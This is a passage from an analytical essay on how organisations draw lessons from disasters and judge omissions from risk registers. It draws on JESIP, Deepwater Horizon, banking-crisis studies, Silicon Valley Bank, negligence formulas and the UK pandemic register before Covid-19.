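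Collier and Mahoney credit the psychologist Donald Campbell with showing why this is more powerful than it sounds. An explanation of a single case has many consequences within that case, and each is a chance to prove the explanation wrong. But Collier and Mahoney argue that process tracing can't cure selection bias. An investigator who chose Denby because the hospital's power failed has still selected it for its outcome, however carefully she reconstructs the night of the flood.

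Coincidences are another difficulty. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) warns that after a single complex accident it may be hard to tell whether the preceding conditions were real precursors or a chance combination. The Denby investigator might discover that the head of estates was on holiday, a delivery had blocked a drain and the night porter was new. With enough detail, she could trace a believable path from each to the power failure.

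Some researchers trace the process in every known case of an outcome instead of one or two. Haggard, Goertz and Peh, in *Large-N Qualitative Analysis (LNQA)*, describe this as an established practice and list many examples. If the regulator did this for her 20 firms, she might find that a risk missing from the template led directly to the collapse of 15 of the 18 that used it and had nothing to do with the collapse of the other three. That would be much better evidence than the figure of 18 out of 20, but she still wouldn't know how many firms had the same gap in their registers and came to no harm.

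Organisations often can't wait for more cases. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) discuss learning from a rare event by experiencing it more richly and by simulating experience. Denby could experience the flood more richly by collecting accounts from nurses, porters, engineers and patients, who would have noticed different things. It could simulate experience by working out what would have happened if the river had stopped a foot lower or the flood had come at noon on a weekday.

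The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) applies the same idea to commercial aviation, where accidents are too rare for airlines to learn much from them alone. It recommends treating a unique event as a detailed story rather than a single data point. This is good advice for finding weaknesses that nobody had thought about. At Denby, for example, the interviews might reveal that only one person had the key to the generator room, and the hospital could have more keys cut without knowing how often lost keys cause disasters.

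A richer account doesn't add any floods to the sample, however, and it leaves more room for hindsight bias. March and colleagues acknowledge that these methods don't guarantee valid knowledge or better performance. Simulations partly avoid this problem because they include cases in which nothing goes wrong, but their results depend on their designers' assumptions.

### A review of British emergencies

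In 2013 Kevin Pollock reviewed British emergencies for JESIP, a national programme to help the police, fire and ambulance services work together. The review concerned how services respond to emergencies rather than what they put on risk registers, but it drew lessons from inquiries in much the same way. It covered major incidents from 1986 to 2010 that had led to a public inquiry into what went wrong. The recurring problems Pollock found included poor communication, inadequate training and a failure to act on earlier recommendations. He concluded that joint working had to become part of the services' culture to be effective.

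JESIP describes these inquiries as a rich base of evidence, and for some purposes they are. The table sorts the conclusions that Pollock or his readers might draw from them.

| Conclusion | Can a review of failures support it? |
|---|---|
| Services have repeatedly had trouble working together in major emergencies | Yes, because each inquiry documents a real case |
| Services that do their own jobs well can still work badly together | Yes, because a few clear cases are enough |
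| Publishing a recommendation doesn't ensure that the problem stops | Yes, because the same problem came back |
| Poor communication made a particular emergency worse | Yes, if that inquiry traced the steps |
| Emergencies go badly more often when services work together poorly | No, because it needs emergencies that went well |
| Services usually fail to learn from earlier inquiries | No, because it needs the cases where they learned |
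| Joint working is effective only if it is part of the culture | No, because it needs cases of effective joint working |

The claim that services fail to learn needs the most caution, because Pollock's sample can't distinguish a service that rarely learns from one that usually does. Suppose 100 emergencies follow a recommendation to use a shared radio channel. In 95 of them the services use the channel and the response goes well. In the other five they don't use it, people die, and an inquiry follows. All five inquiries will report that the services failed to learn the lesson, although they applied it 95% of the time. That figure is only illustrative, and the real rate may be very different.

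His conclusion about culture has a different weakness. It states a necessary condition for success, so only a success without that condition could disprove it. If two services with separate cultures had once worked together perfectly because they had a good written plan, there would probably have been no inquiry into the response, and the review would not have included the case. Pollock may well be right about culture, but if he was wrong, he had little chance of finding out from these cases.

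The inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing later criticised the emergency services for not embedding JESIP's principles in their practice. By then JESIP had produced national guidance and a joint decision-making model, so this failure supports the same kind of conclusion as the others, namely that having these on paper was not sufficient.

There is some evidence about services that Pollock's method would have missed. In January 2015 JESIP's ministerial board commissioned the police inspectorate, HMIC, to lead a review of how far the emergency services had adopted the programme, whether or not they had been involved in a disaster. HMIC's *Review published on how the police, fire and ambulance services work together* reports some good examples, but also that joint working was very inconsistent across the country and not yet routine.

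If the services often worked together poorly everywhere, it is less surprising that inquiries repeatedly found this, just as 90% of failed firms using a template is unsurprising if 90% of the survivors used it too. The services still had good reasons to improve, since inquiries had shown how poor co-ordination could hamper a rescue. But learning how much an improvement would reduce deaths would require comparing emergencies where the services worked together well with similar ones where they didn't.

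## Which lessons survive when organisations that escaped are studied too?

The review of British emergencies lacked a comparison with organisations that escaped, but such comparisons exist for a few well-known disasters. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, members of Congress compared BP's spill plan with its rivals' plans. Supervisors and economists compared banks that did well in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 with banks that did badly. Other economists compared Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, with the rest of the American banking system.

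### Walruses in the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010 BP lost control of a well it was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died on the Deepwater Horizon rig, and eight weeks later oil was still pouring into the sea. BP's spill response plan, a document related in purpose to a risk register, ran to more than 500 pages and discussed how to protect walruses, which haven't lived in the Gulf for millions of years. We can't conclude from this plan alone that BP had the disaster because it took safety less seriously than its rivals did.

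Congress then obtained the plans of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (2010) is the transcript of a hearing with the heads of these four companies and BP. Edward Markey, who chaired the hearing, called the five plans "90 percent identical", but his statement did not explain how the figure was calculated. One contractor, The Response Group, had written all five. BP's plan and two of the others gave a phone number for a scientist who had died in 2005.

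Reports differ on how many plans mentioned walruses, but the transcript shows that four out of five did. Markey said that three companies besides BP had included them, and he questioned the heads of ExxonMobil, Chevron and ConocoPhillips about it, which leaves Shell as the exception. The Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming's *Waxman, Markey, Stupak Question Oil Companies on Spill Response Plans* (2010) quotes a letter Markey and two colleagues wrote later that month, which says the companies' plans in general mentioned walruses. Oil & Gas Journal's *House panel cites similarities in majors' spill plans* (2010) gives the same impression.

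The flaws in the spill plans were real, but they can't explain why BP had the blowout and the others didn't. Three companies whose plans covered walruses kept control of their wells. An odds ratio can't be calculated for the text that all five plans shared, because no company lacked it. A spill plan is also used only after oil has escaped, so a better one would not have prevented the blowout.

The similarity does strengthen a different lesson, which is that the other four companies had as much reason as BP to rewrite their spill plans. BP claimed in its plan that it could handle a spill of 250,000 barrels a day. At the time of the hearing the well was leaking perhaps 40,000, and BP was capturing about 15,000. ExxonMobil's instructions for an uncontrolled leak matched BP's almost word for word. All four companies relied on the same spill contractor as BP and the same stock of chemicals for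 breaking up oil, so their plans would probably have failed too.

Rex Tillerson, ExxonMobil's chief executive, defended the similarity between oil companies' plans on the grounds that the companies share boats, booms and skimmers. That is a fair point about the equipment, but it doesn't excuse the references to walruses, which he agreed were an embarrassment.

### Would another company have drilled the well differently?

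The heads of ExxonMobil, Chevron and Shell all told the hearing that they would not have drilled the well the way BP did. BP had lined it with a single string of steel pipe from top to bottom. According to Henry Waxman, who chaired the full committee, a BP review had recommended against this design because a seal at the wellhead would be the only barrier to gas if the cement failed. Rex Tillerson of ExxonMobil added that his company would have tested the cement before removing the heavy mud that held back the pressure.

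They already knew the outcome when they said this, and they had good reason to distance themselves from BP. Joe Barton, the committee's senior Republican, compared the discussion to a radio phone-in on the morning after a football team has lost. The BP review is better evidence because it predates the blowout.

Wells that didn't blow out would provide a stronger test. Tillerson put the number of other deepwater wells at 14,000. As with the regulator's template, the important figure is how many of them shared BP's design.

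BP's rivals ExxonMobil and Chevron may well have been safer than BP, but their clean records are weak evidence of it. ExxonMobil had drilled 262 deepwater wells in ten years. If one deepwater well in 14,000 ends in disaster, a company with average standards has a 98% chance of drilling 262 without a disaster. A company whose wells were ten times as dangerous would still have an 83% chance, and about a 76% chance if it drilled 375, as Chevron had since 1987.

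A presidential commission later blamed management failure at BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. University of Alaska Anchorage's *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause* (2011) quotes its conclusion that better management would almost certainly have prevented the blowout. Investigators can support such a claim by tracing the decisions in a single case. But the commission also concluded that the failures "place in doubt the safety culture of the entire industry", as Process Engineering's *US final report* (2011) reports. That claim needs evidence about other companies. The shared spill plans provide some, and both contractors worked for BP's competitors, but neither fact shows how safely those competitors drilled.

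### Eleven banks and an early verdict

In the second half of 2007, large banks began to lose heavily on securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit. For the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), supervisors from five countries studied why some banks were losing much more than others. They sent a questionnaire to eleven of the largest banking and securities firms and met their senior managers in November 2007. They deliberately included firms that had done well, which inquiries into a single collapse don't do.

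The supervisors identified four practices that distinguished the better performers:

- Managers shared information about risks across the whole firm. Some spotted the danger by mid-2006 and had up to a year to reduce their exposure while this was still affordable.
- Staff made their own valuations of complex securities. Weaker firms leaned on credit rating agencies and kept valuing the supposedly safest slices of mortgage debt at or near full price.
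- The people who raised the firm's money worked closely with those who managed its risks.
- Managers used several measures of risk and could quickly change the assumptions behind them.

These lessons are plausible, but the supervisors already knew how each firm had fared when they judged its practices, and they relied mainly on discussions with its managers. The same heated argument between traders and risk staff might sound like healthy debate at a firm that sold its mortgages in time and like an ignored warning at one that kept them.

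The crisis also wasn't over. In its cover letter to the report, dated 6 March 2008, the Senior Supervisors Group called this the most important caveat. All eleven firms had raised enough cash to keep operating through the end of 2007, though it cost them more than before. Later that March, the investment bank Bear Stearns lost the overnight loans it depended on and had to sell itself, and in September Lehman Brothers went bankrupt.

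In October 2009 the Senior Supervisors Group returned to the subject in *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008*. The report still credited the four practices with separating better from worse performers in the earlier period, but it focused on funding. Many firms had bought assets that were hard to sell, using short-term loans, often overnight ones, that they had to keep renewing. When lenders stopped renewing the loans, the firms couldn't raise the money in time.

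The distinction between firms that escaped and firms that didn't had also weakened by 2009. Nearly all the major global institutions had come under strain, and most had needed some form of assistance. Even firms that had managed without government support often accepted that incentives and controls had failed across the industry. A practice that separated winners from losers in December 2007 might have done little more than delay the losses.

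The later report gives another reason to be cautious about interview evidence. Twenty firms assessed their own risk management against published recommendations, and supervisors found the results too positive overall. Managers who overrated their controls in 2009 may have done the same in November 2007.

Of the four original lessons, the one about funding held up best, because the firms that suffered least had resisted too much short-term borrowing. The other three are harder to judge. Neither report lists which firms did better in 2007, so readers can't check whether the same ones stayed ahead in 2008.

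### Boards that served their shareholders

A report for the OECD concluded in 2008 that weak corporate governance was to an important extent responsible for the crisis. If so, banks with better governance should have lost less. Beltratti and Stulz (2009), in *Why Did Some Banks Perform Better During the Credit Crisis?*, tested this on 98 banks from 20 countries, each with assets of more than $50 billion at the end of 2006.

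They measured performance by shareholders' returns in dollars from July 2007 to December 2008. They measured governance with data that the firm RiskMetrics had collected for 2006. Their board index covered 25 features, including director independence and committee make-up, and a higher score meant a board more favourable to shareholders. As in the study of pandemic warnings in company filings, the records predated the event, so knowledge of the outcome couldn't influence them. The economists also kept banks that merged or went bankrupt during the crisis, so the worst failures didn't drop out of the sample.

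The table compares the quarter of banks that did worst in the crisis with the quarter that did best.

| Average for each group | Worst quarter | Best quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Return, July 2007 to December 2008 | −87.4% | −16.6% |
| Return in 2006 | 33.1% | 7.8% |
| Board index | 13.8 | 10.8 |
| Deposits as a share of assets, end of 2006 | 52.7% | 72.7% |

The banks that did worst had more shareholder-friendly boards, the opposite of what the OECD's explanation would predict. When Beltratti and Stulz allowed for differences between countries, each extra point on the index was associated with a return about 5 percentage points lower. The three-point gap in the table therefore corresponds to about 15 points of the 71-percentage-point difference between the two groups' returns. The indices they used for auditing, executive pay and takeover defences had no consistent relationship with performance.

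Beltratti and Stulz write that this "does not mean that good governance is bad". They suggest that some boards pushed managers to make as much money as possible for shareholders, and that the managers took risks that looked worthwhile in 2006. These boards may instead have made managers reveal bad news sooner, which would have lowered share prices even if the banks had taken no extra risk. Beltratti and Stulz think this less likely, because banks with such boards also did worse in the month after Lehman's bankruptcy, when a reputation for openness should have helped. Among 41 banks with suitable data, those with more shareholder-friendly boards also wrote off a larger share of their assets.

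*The credit crisis around the globe* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2012), the published version of the study, describes its evidence as a substantial challenge to the view that poor governance was a major cause. The evidence counts strongly against trying to make banks safer by giving shareholders more say, but less against other versions of the OECD's lesson. The index didn't measure whether directors understood mortgage securities or listened to their risk staff, and a board could score well on independence while doing neither.

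The result also depends on when researchers make the comparison. Someone choosing successful banks to study at the end of 2006 would have picked many of those that were about to do worst, because their shares had just risen by a third. If they had then looked for features these banks shared, they would have found shareholder-friendly boards and recommended them.

The lessons also depend on which outcome is measured. With other factors held constant, banks in countries with powerful supervisors gave shareholders lower returns in the crisis. One explanation the economists offer is that these supervisors made banks raise more capital, which was expensive for existing shareholders. A depositor or a taxpayer might count the same intervention as a success.

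### Risk officers with influence

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli came closer to measuring what the supervisors had asked about in their interviews. They used public filings to score the risk function at 72 large American bank holding companies (firms that own banks). They recorded whether each company had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. They also recorded whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average. They combined these six items into one index using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that calculates the weights from the data.

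Their main outcome was tail risk, the danger of very large losses. For each bank and year, they averaged the losses on the 5% of trading days when the bank's shares did worst, about 12 or 13 days. The mean across all banks and years was 4.7% a day.

Banks with stronger risk functions in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. A one-standard-deviation increase in the index of risk function strength was associated with about 11% lower tail risk. From 1995 to 2010, the figure was about 5% when comparing different banks and 13% when comparing each bank with itself at other times. A 13% reduction would take the average loss on a very bad day from 4.7% to 4.1%, which is useful but wouldn't save a bank from a severe crisis.

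This is compatible with the finding about boards because the two studies measured different things. A board can be devoted to its shareholders and still leave its chief risk officer with no influence. The outcomes were also distinct, because a bank can lose most of its value through a long series of moderately bad days.

### Cautious owners and a new law

A strong risk function may be associated with low losses without causing them. Suppose there are 100 banks, half with cautious owners and half with bold ones. Cautious owners are more likely to set up a strong risk function, and they also avoid dangerous investments. The table shows how many banks suffer a large loss if the risk function makes no difference.

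| Owners | Large losses with a strong risk function | Large losses with a weak one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 of 40 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Bold | 5 of 10 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| All banks | 9 of 50 (18%) | 21 of 50 (42%) |

An investigator who sees only the bottom row would think that a strong risk function more than halves the chance of a large loss. This error comes from confounding, in which a third factor, here the owners' attitude, affects both the supposed cause and the outcome.

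Ellul and Yerramilli similarly found that the banks with the worst trading days in 1998, when a financial crisis in Russia spread to other markets, had weaker risk functions than other banks over the following decade. They also didn't strengthen those functions any more than other banks did, as they might have if they had learned from the experience. This suggests that some banks have a lasting appetite for risk.

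Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of any lasting appetite for risk, and the link between strong risk functions and low tail risk remained. The comparison doesn't remove the effect of changes in that appetite. For example, a new chief executive might sell the riskiest businesses and promote the chief risk officer in the same year. The two economists ran further tests and concluded that such changes couldn't account for the whole result, but they admit that the explanations are very difficult to separate.

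The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offered a better test because it made some banks adopt risk oversight whether or not their owners were cautious. The Act was a response to the banking crisis, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023). It required larger American banks to have a board risk committee, and the largest to have a chief risk officer as well. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024) compares how risk changed before and after the Act at different groups of banks, and at banks just above and below the size limits. The comparison included banks that the law forced to act and banks that already complied, according to Drexel LeBow, a business school. The study found no evidence that either requirement affected risk. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, by Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues,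 likewise found that setting up a risk committee does not reduce a bank's risk on average.

A committee can formally exist but may have little influence, so these results are compatible with a benefit from powerful risk officers. Every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, yet the banks fared very differently. The timing may also have hidden a benefit, because the years just after the law were much calmer than 2008, and the effect of a safeguard against rare disasters is hard to detect in calm years.

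There is little evidence that appointing a chief risk officer reduces a bank's losses. There is stronger evidence for giving that officer influence, though some of the apparent benefit probably comes from other differences between the banks that do this and those that don't.

### Silicon Valley Bank's depositors

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, after customers rushed to withdraw their money. Over the previous year the main American interest rate had risen from about 0.1% to 4.6%. The increase lowered the market value of bonds and mortgages that banks had bought when rates were low, but banks could record many of them at their old values. An investigator who studied only this bank could easily conclude that unrecognised losses had destroyed it and that supervisors should look for other banks with large unrecognised losses.

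*Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2023) estimated these losses for every insured bank in the United States. Banks report to regulators how long their loans and securities have left to run. The paper marked down each category by the fall in the market price of similar assets and found that the average bank's assets had lost about 10% of their value.

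About 500 banks, or 10% of the total, had larger unrecognised losses than Silicon Valley Bank, and 10% of banks had less capital, so neither of these common warning signs singled it out. But only 1% had higher uninsured leverage, the share of a bank's assets funded by debt without government insurance. Uninsured deposits funded 78% of Silicon Valley Bank's assets, while uninsured debt funded about 6% of assets at a bank near the bottom of the range.

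Uninsured depositors may lose money if their bank fails, so they have a reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. Their withdrawals make failure more likely, which gives the remaining depositors a stronger reason to leave. Depositors have no reason to run if the bank's assets have kept their value, because it can then repay everyone. The lesson about unrecognised losses therefore survives, but only in combination with the lesson about depositors.

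An investigator could also find an unusual feature like this by luck. If she compared one failed bank with all the others on 100 unrelated measures, she would expect it to be in the most extreme 1% on one of them. Jiang and colleagues probably did not find theirs this way, because several of them had developed the measure of uninsured leverage in 2020, before the bank failed. Two other banks that failed soon afterwards, Signature and First Republic, also combined large losses with many uninsured depositors.

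About fifty American banks, or 1%, had higher uninsured leverage than Silicon Valley Bank. Only a few banks had failed by early 2024, so most of these fifty had survived. Some had smaller losses. Others may have benefited when the authorities intervened to calm depositors, in which case their survival is poor evidence that they were sound.

Some survivors may have been lucky. In the economists' model, one bank can fail while another with identical accounts survives. Depositors leave their money in a bank they expect to survive, but if enough of them expect a run, they cause one. Jiang and colleagues say they can't calculate the probability of a run at any particular bank. Comparing failed banks with survivors can therefore identify which banks were vulnerable, but it may never explain why one vulnerable bank failed on a particular day and another didn't.

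### One crisis is one test

Comparing many banks in a single crisis gives less information than one might expect from the number of banks, because they all face the same crisis. A hundred hospitals on separate rivers would experience many different floods over ten years, but if they all stand on the same river, a single flood may determine which ones look well prepared. Hospitals with generators on the first floor will do best if the water stays low, but only those with generators on the roof will keep their power in a higher flood.

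The 98 banks in Beltratti and Stulz's study also faced a common hazard, the 2008 financial crisis. Those that relied more on deposits tended to do better, which makes sense because the most dangerous funding in 2008 came from short-term lenders in the markets. A supervisor could reasonably have concluded that deposits were a safer source of funds.

By that standard, Silicon Valley Bank would have looked very safe. Its uninsured deposits made up 92.5% of all its deposits and funded 78% of its assets, so deposits as a whole funded about 84%, well above the average of 72.7% for the banks that did best in 2008. The earlier comparison was accurate, but it grouped together deposits that customers had little reason to withdraw and deposits that they could withdraw within two days.

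## How can one tell whether an omission was a mistake at the time?

Whether an author was wrong to leave a risk off a register depends on what they could have known and how they should have weighed it. Comparing organisations can show which practices go with fewer disasters, but it doesn't settle whether a particular omission was a mistake. The reviewer has to judge that after the disaster, which is itself new evidence about the hazard, so some of what looks like hindsight bias is sound reasoning.

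### What one disaster fairly teaches

Suppose a reviewer knows that a type of chemical store can explode, but not how easily. She thinks it 90% likely that a given store has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding each year, and 10% likely that the chance is 1 in 50. Within a year, the store explodes. That was 20 times as likely under the second figure, so she should now believe it more. Bayes' theorem gives its new weight:

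(10% × 1/50) ÷ (10% × 1/50 + 90% × 1/1,000) = 0.0020 ÷ 0.0029 ≈ 69%

When she averages over both possibilities, her estimate of the yearly chance rises from 0.29% to about 1.4%. She has learned something about the store, so the increase involves no bias.

The person who wrote the register had no explosion to learn from, so the reviewer can judge them only by the 10%. Suppose an explosion would cost £2 million and the organisation uses the riverside hospital's threshold of £10,000 a year. The exposure was £5,800 a year before the explosion, too low for the register, but afterwards it is about £28,000 for a similar store, which is high enough to include. An inquiry can therefore be right to recommend a new entry even if it was right to leave the risk off the old register.

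The register's author may still have misjudged the evidence available at the time. Suppose an explosion would cost £4 million and the author used only the more likely probability, 1 in 1,000. That gives an exposure of £4,000, which is below the threshold. But including the 10% possibility that the probability was higher raises the exposure to £11,600, and that possibility accounts for more than two thirds of the total. A competent colleague could have pointed this out before any explosion.

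One explosion is even weaker evidence about registers in general. Given her original beliefs, the reviewer should have expected about one explosion a year among 345 organisations with such stores. If a tenth of the stores are the dangerous kind, those 35 or so would average 0.69 explosions a year in total, and the other 310 would average 0.31.

The stores that didn't explode can also change what she should believe about the hazard. So far, each store has had its own level of danger. If all 345 instead hold the same chemical in the same tanks, they share one unknown chance of exploding. If that chance is 1 in 50 a year, about seven should explode each year. If exactly one explodes in a year, the probability she gives to the 1 in 50 figure should fall from 10% to about 0.3%. A reviewer who looked only at the explosion would have raised it to 69%.

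### Warnings, false alarms and peers

To judge an omission, a reviewer can start with the warnings that existed when the author wrote the register. By this test, Denby clearly made a mistake, because the hospital had a flood map in its own office. The warnings must be dated, because memories shift after a disaster, and they must concern the omitted hazard.

Nail's *Legal Risk Management* describes an unusually well-documented case. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire in mid-air after fuel touched a hot pipe, killing everyone on board. A review by the judge Charles Haddon-Cave identified seven earlier incidents as missed opportunities to spot the danger, including a near miss involving the same combination of components. To judge how much those seven should have alarmed anyone at the time, a reviewer would also need to count the leaks and faults that were not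 followed by a disaster.

Haddon-Cave also found a mistake that can be identified without knowing about the fire. The people who assessed the aircraft's safety widely assumed it was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But if the fleet had a 5% chance each year of losing an aircraft this way, it would still have a 21% chance of having no losses in 30 years. The clean record was weak evidence of safety, and the assessors could have worked that out at the time.

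False alarms affect how much attention a warning deserves, but they don't automatically excuse ignoring it. Suppose staff raise 200 equally strong warnings over ten years, and two of them come true. Acting on each warning costs £20,000, or £4 million in total. Ignoring them all is cheaper if each disaster costs £1 million, but acting on them all is cheaper if each costs £5 million, even though 99% of the warnings are false. Someone who doesn't know which two came true should judge which warnings were equally strong, because knowing the outcome will make those two look more convincing.

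Other organisations' registers offer a rough check on what a competent author would have listed. If nine out of ten similar hospitals listed flooding, the tenth needs a good reason for leaving it out. If the others left it out too, that is weaker evidence that the omission was reasonable, because organisations copy one another. Several oil companies' spill plans for the Gulf of Mexico, for example, mentioned walruses, which do not live there. In 1932 the American judge Learned Hand held tug owners liable for lacking working radios even though most tugs had none, reasoning that a whole industry can lag behind.

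A reviewer should also look for evidence that someone considered the risk and rejected it for a stated reason. A dated note such as "one in a million, based on ten years of flight records" lets the reviewer check the reasoning. Without a note, the reviewer can't tell whether the author weighed the risk sensibly or never thought of it. The recorded reason may still be a bad one, and an organisation that expects to be sued may write its reasons with a future court in mind.

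### Was the precaution worth its cost?

Hand also gave his name to the best-known formula for negligence, which he set out in 1947 in a case about a barge that had broken loose. Someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss:

B < P × L

The calculation compares the burden of the precaution (B) with the expected loss, which is the probability (P) multiplied by the loss (L). The Duluth bridge experiment is based on it. At Denby, moving the generators would cost £20,000 a year when spread over 20 years, ignoring interest, well below the expected loss of £100,000.

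Most precautions remove only part of a risk, so their cost should be compared with the expected loss they prevent. If moving the generators had prevented only a tenth of the expected loss, the benefit would have been £10,000 a year and the hospital would have been right to leave them where they were. It might still have listed the flood, since an entry takes little effort and could lead someone to find a cheaper solution.

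The probability and the loss must also describe the same event. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* reproduces a briefing that a British health secretary received in 2018. The briefing gave a 3% annual chance of a pandemic, based on three in the twentieth century, and a worst-case toll of 750,000 deaths. Multiplying these gives 22,500 deaths a year, which is much too high, because most pandemics don't reach the worst case. Those three influenza pandemics killed about 270,000 people in Britain, an average of 2,700 a year over the century. The official who wrote the briefing didn't multiply the two numbers, but a hurried reader could easily make that mistake.

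British law uses a related standard for the main health and safety offences. According to Nail, a company can defend itself by showing that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. But he warns that courts and the public will often judge a company by the outcome as well as by the quality of its procedures. Even a register that passes every test here may therefore not protect its author from blame.

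### When the loss is enormous

A very large loss can make an omission unjustified even if the event is very unlikely. For example, if the government is willing to spend £2 million to prevent one death, an epidemic that would kill 200,000 people represents a loss of £400 billion. A plan that costs £1 million a year and would prevent 5% of the deaths would avoid £20 billion of that loss if the epidemic came.

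| Chance of the epidemic each year | Expected saving each year | Is the plan worth £1 million a year? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | £200 million | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | £20 million | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | £2 million | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | £200,000 | No |

At 1 in 10,000 a year, the epidemic might not happen for many lifetimes, yet the plan would be worth twice its cost. An event with the same probability and a loss of £5 million has an expected loss of only £500 a year, so an author could reasonably leave it off the register.

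One objection is that this argument would justify adding entries to the register without end. Anyone can imagine another catastrophe, assume a larger loss and insist that nobody can prove the chance is below 1 in 10,000. If someone did this 10,000 times, each plan would pass the test on its own, but all the plans together would cost £10 billion a year.

The reply is right about individual guesses, but history limits how high they can be in total. If ten thousand separate catastrophes each had a 1 in 10,000 annual chance, about one would strike every year. In the century before Covid-19, Britain had one peacetime disaster on this scale, the influenza of 1918. If the combined chance is about 1% a year, a hundred serious candidates average 1 in 10,000 each and every plan is still worth its cost, but with ten thousand candidates the average falls to one in a million and no plan is. An author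 therefore needs some evidence that a candidate is more likely than average, such as near misses or a known mechanism. One plan can also cover several catastrophes with similar effects.

One country's history is too short to fix the total at exactly 1%, and it provides little evidence about new technologies. But it can show when the combined probability of a list of catastrophes is far too high.

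### Britain's register before Covid-19

The Cabinet Office published its last National Risk Register before the Covid-19 pandemic in September 2017. It estimated that an influenza pandemic might make up to half the population ill and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, while an emerging infectious disease might make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100. By June 2023, the official number of British deaths involving Covid-19 was over 225,000. That is well within the range for influenza, but more than 2,000 times the maximum for an emerging disease.

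The classified assessment behind the public register was slightly less optimistic. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, shows that the 2016 version assumed 101 to 1,000 deaths from an emerging disease and the 2019 version assumed 200. The register therefore included a new disease and a pandemic, but not a new disease that became a pandemic.

Some of the warnings predate the register. SARS killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003, about one in ten of those known to have caught it. MERS, another coronavirus disease, appeared in Saudi Arabia in 2012 and caused a large outbreak in South Korean hospitals in 2015. The most revealing warning came in February 2013, when a government committee on dangerous pathogens advised that another emerging infection was probable, but that it could not yet estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The Department of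 Health nevertheless based its worst case entirely on SARS. Officials had replaced the committee's uncertainty about the impact with a figure of about 200 deaths, and they could have seen the problem with that in 2013.

Other evidence in Hallett's report is less useful for judging the 2017 edition because it came later. In June 2023, Jimmy Whitworth, an expert on infectious disease, said that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. An American report on preparing for a severe respiratory pandemic came out in September 2019, two years after the register.

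Officials also had good reason to doubt that the next outbreak would be different, because many earlier alarms had led to little or no harm in Britain. The Cabinet Office counted more than 30 new or newly recognised diseases around the world in the 25 years before 2017. Hallett lists four large outbreaks this century that stopped short of a pandemic: SARS, MERS in Saudi Arabia, MERS in South Korea, and Ebola in West Africa. In Britain, SARS and Ebola killed nobody and MERS killed three people.

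But that record can't justify leaving out a larger outbreak as too unlikely. If the chance of a pandemic from a new disease other than influenza were 1% a year, there would still be a 78% chance of going 25 years without one. The register's cut-off was a 1 in 20,000 chance over five years, so officials would have had to believe that such a pandemic happened less than once in 100,000 years. HIV had spread around the world since 1981 and killed about 25,000 people in Britain. Those deaths were spread over decades, so HIV was a different kind of emergency, but it should have made a limit of 100 deaths look odd.

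Hallett reports that experts throughout the Western world considered pandemic influenza the greatest large-scale threat to health, and she agrees that it still is. This partly defends Britain, because it supports putting influenza first, but it doesn't explain why Britain assumed that outbreaks of every other disease would stay small. It would help to know what South Korea's assessments contained in 2017, since officials there had just dealt with MERS, although they also had more reason to worry than British officials did.

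Hallett found that the assessors had not considered, and so had not rejected, the risk of a new disease that reached pandemic scale and needed contact tracing. They assumed that the influenza scenario would represent all pandemics. That resembles an accepted reason for leaving a risk off the British register, which is that a more likely risk would have much the same effects. The assumption was partly true, because any severe pandemic fills hospitals and keeps people off work. But the influenza scenario left out measures to stop the spread, and the 2019 scenario for an emerging disease assumed that basic contact tracing would control it. Neither scenario led officials to ask how they would trace and isolate people on a national scale.

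Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that it wasn't reasonable to plan for everything and that her staff didn't realistically have the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios. A reviewer should take this seriously, since inquiries seldom have to staff their own recommendations. But one more scenario is a modest demand. With the invented figures above, a plan costing £1 million a year would save an average of £100 million a year if such a pandemic had a 1 in 200 chance. If the plan had only a 1 in 20 chance of working, it would still save an average of £5 million a year.

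Together, the tests suggest that leaving out a large epidemic of a new disease was a mistake at the time. The 2013 advice and the very low cut-off are the strongest evidence, because neither depends on anything that happened in 2020. Including a scenario with a worst case in the tens of thousands, and noting that experts couldn't estimate the upper limit, would have avoided the mistake without requiring anyone to predict Covid-19.

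It is much less certain that a better register would have saved many lives. British officials had ranked influenza as the top emergency risk for years and had had a pandemic strategy since 2011, but according to Hallett, they virtually abandoned it when they first had to use it.

Anyone could have found one fault before the pandemic, in any year from 2008 to 2019, by asking to see a plan. Throughout that period, officials repeatedly wrote in their risk assessments that the Department of Health had a national plan for SARS. When Hallett asked for it, the government couldn't produce one. She received only interim plans from two public health agencies, and is not satisfied that a national plan ever existed.

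### Did the inquiry judge with hindsight?

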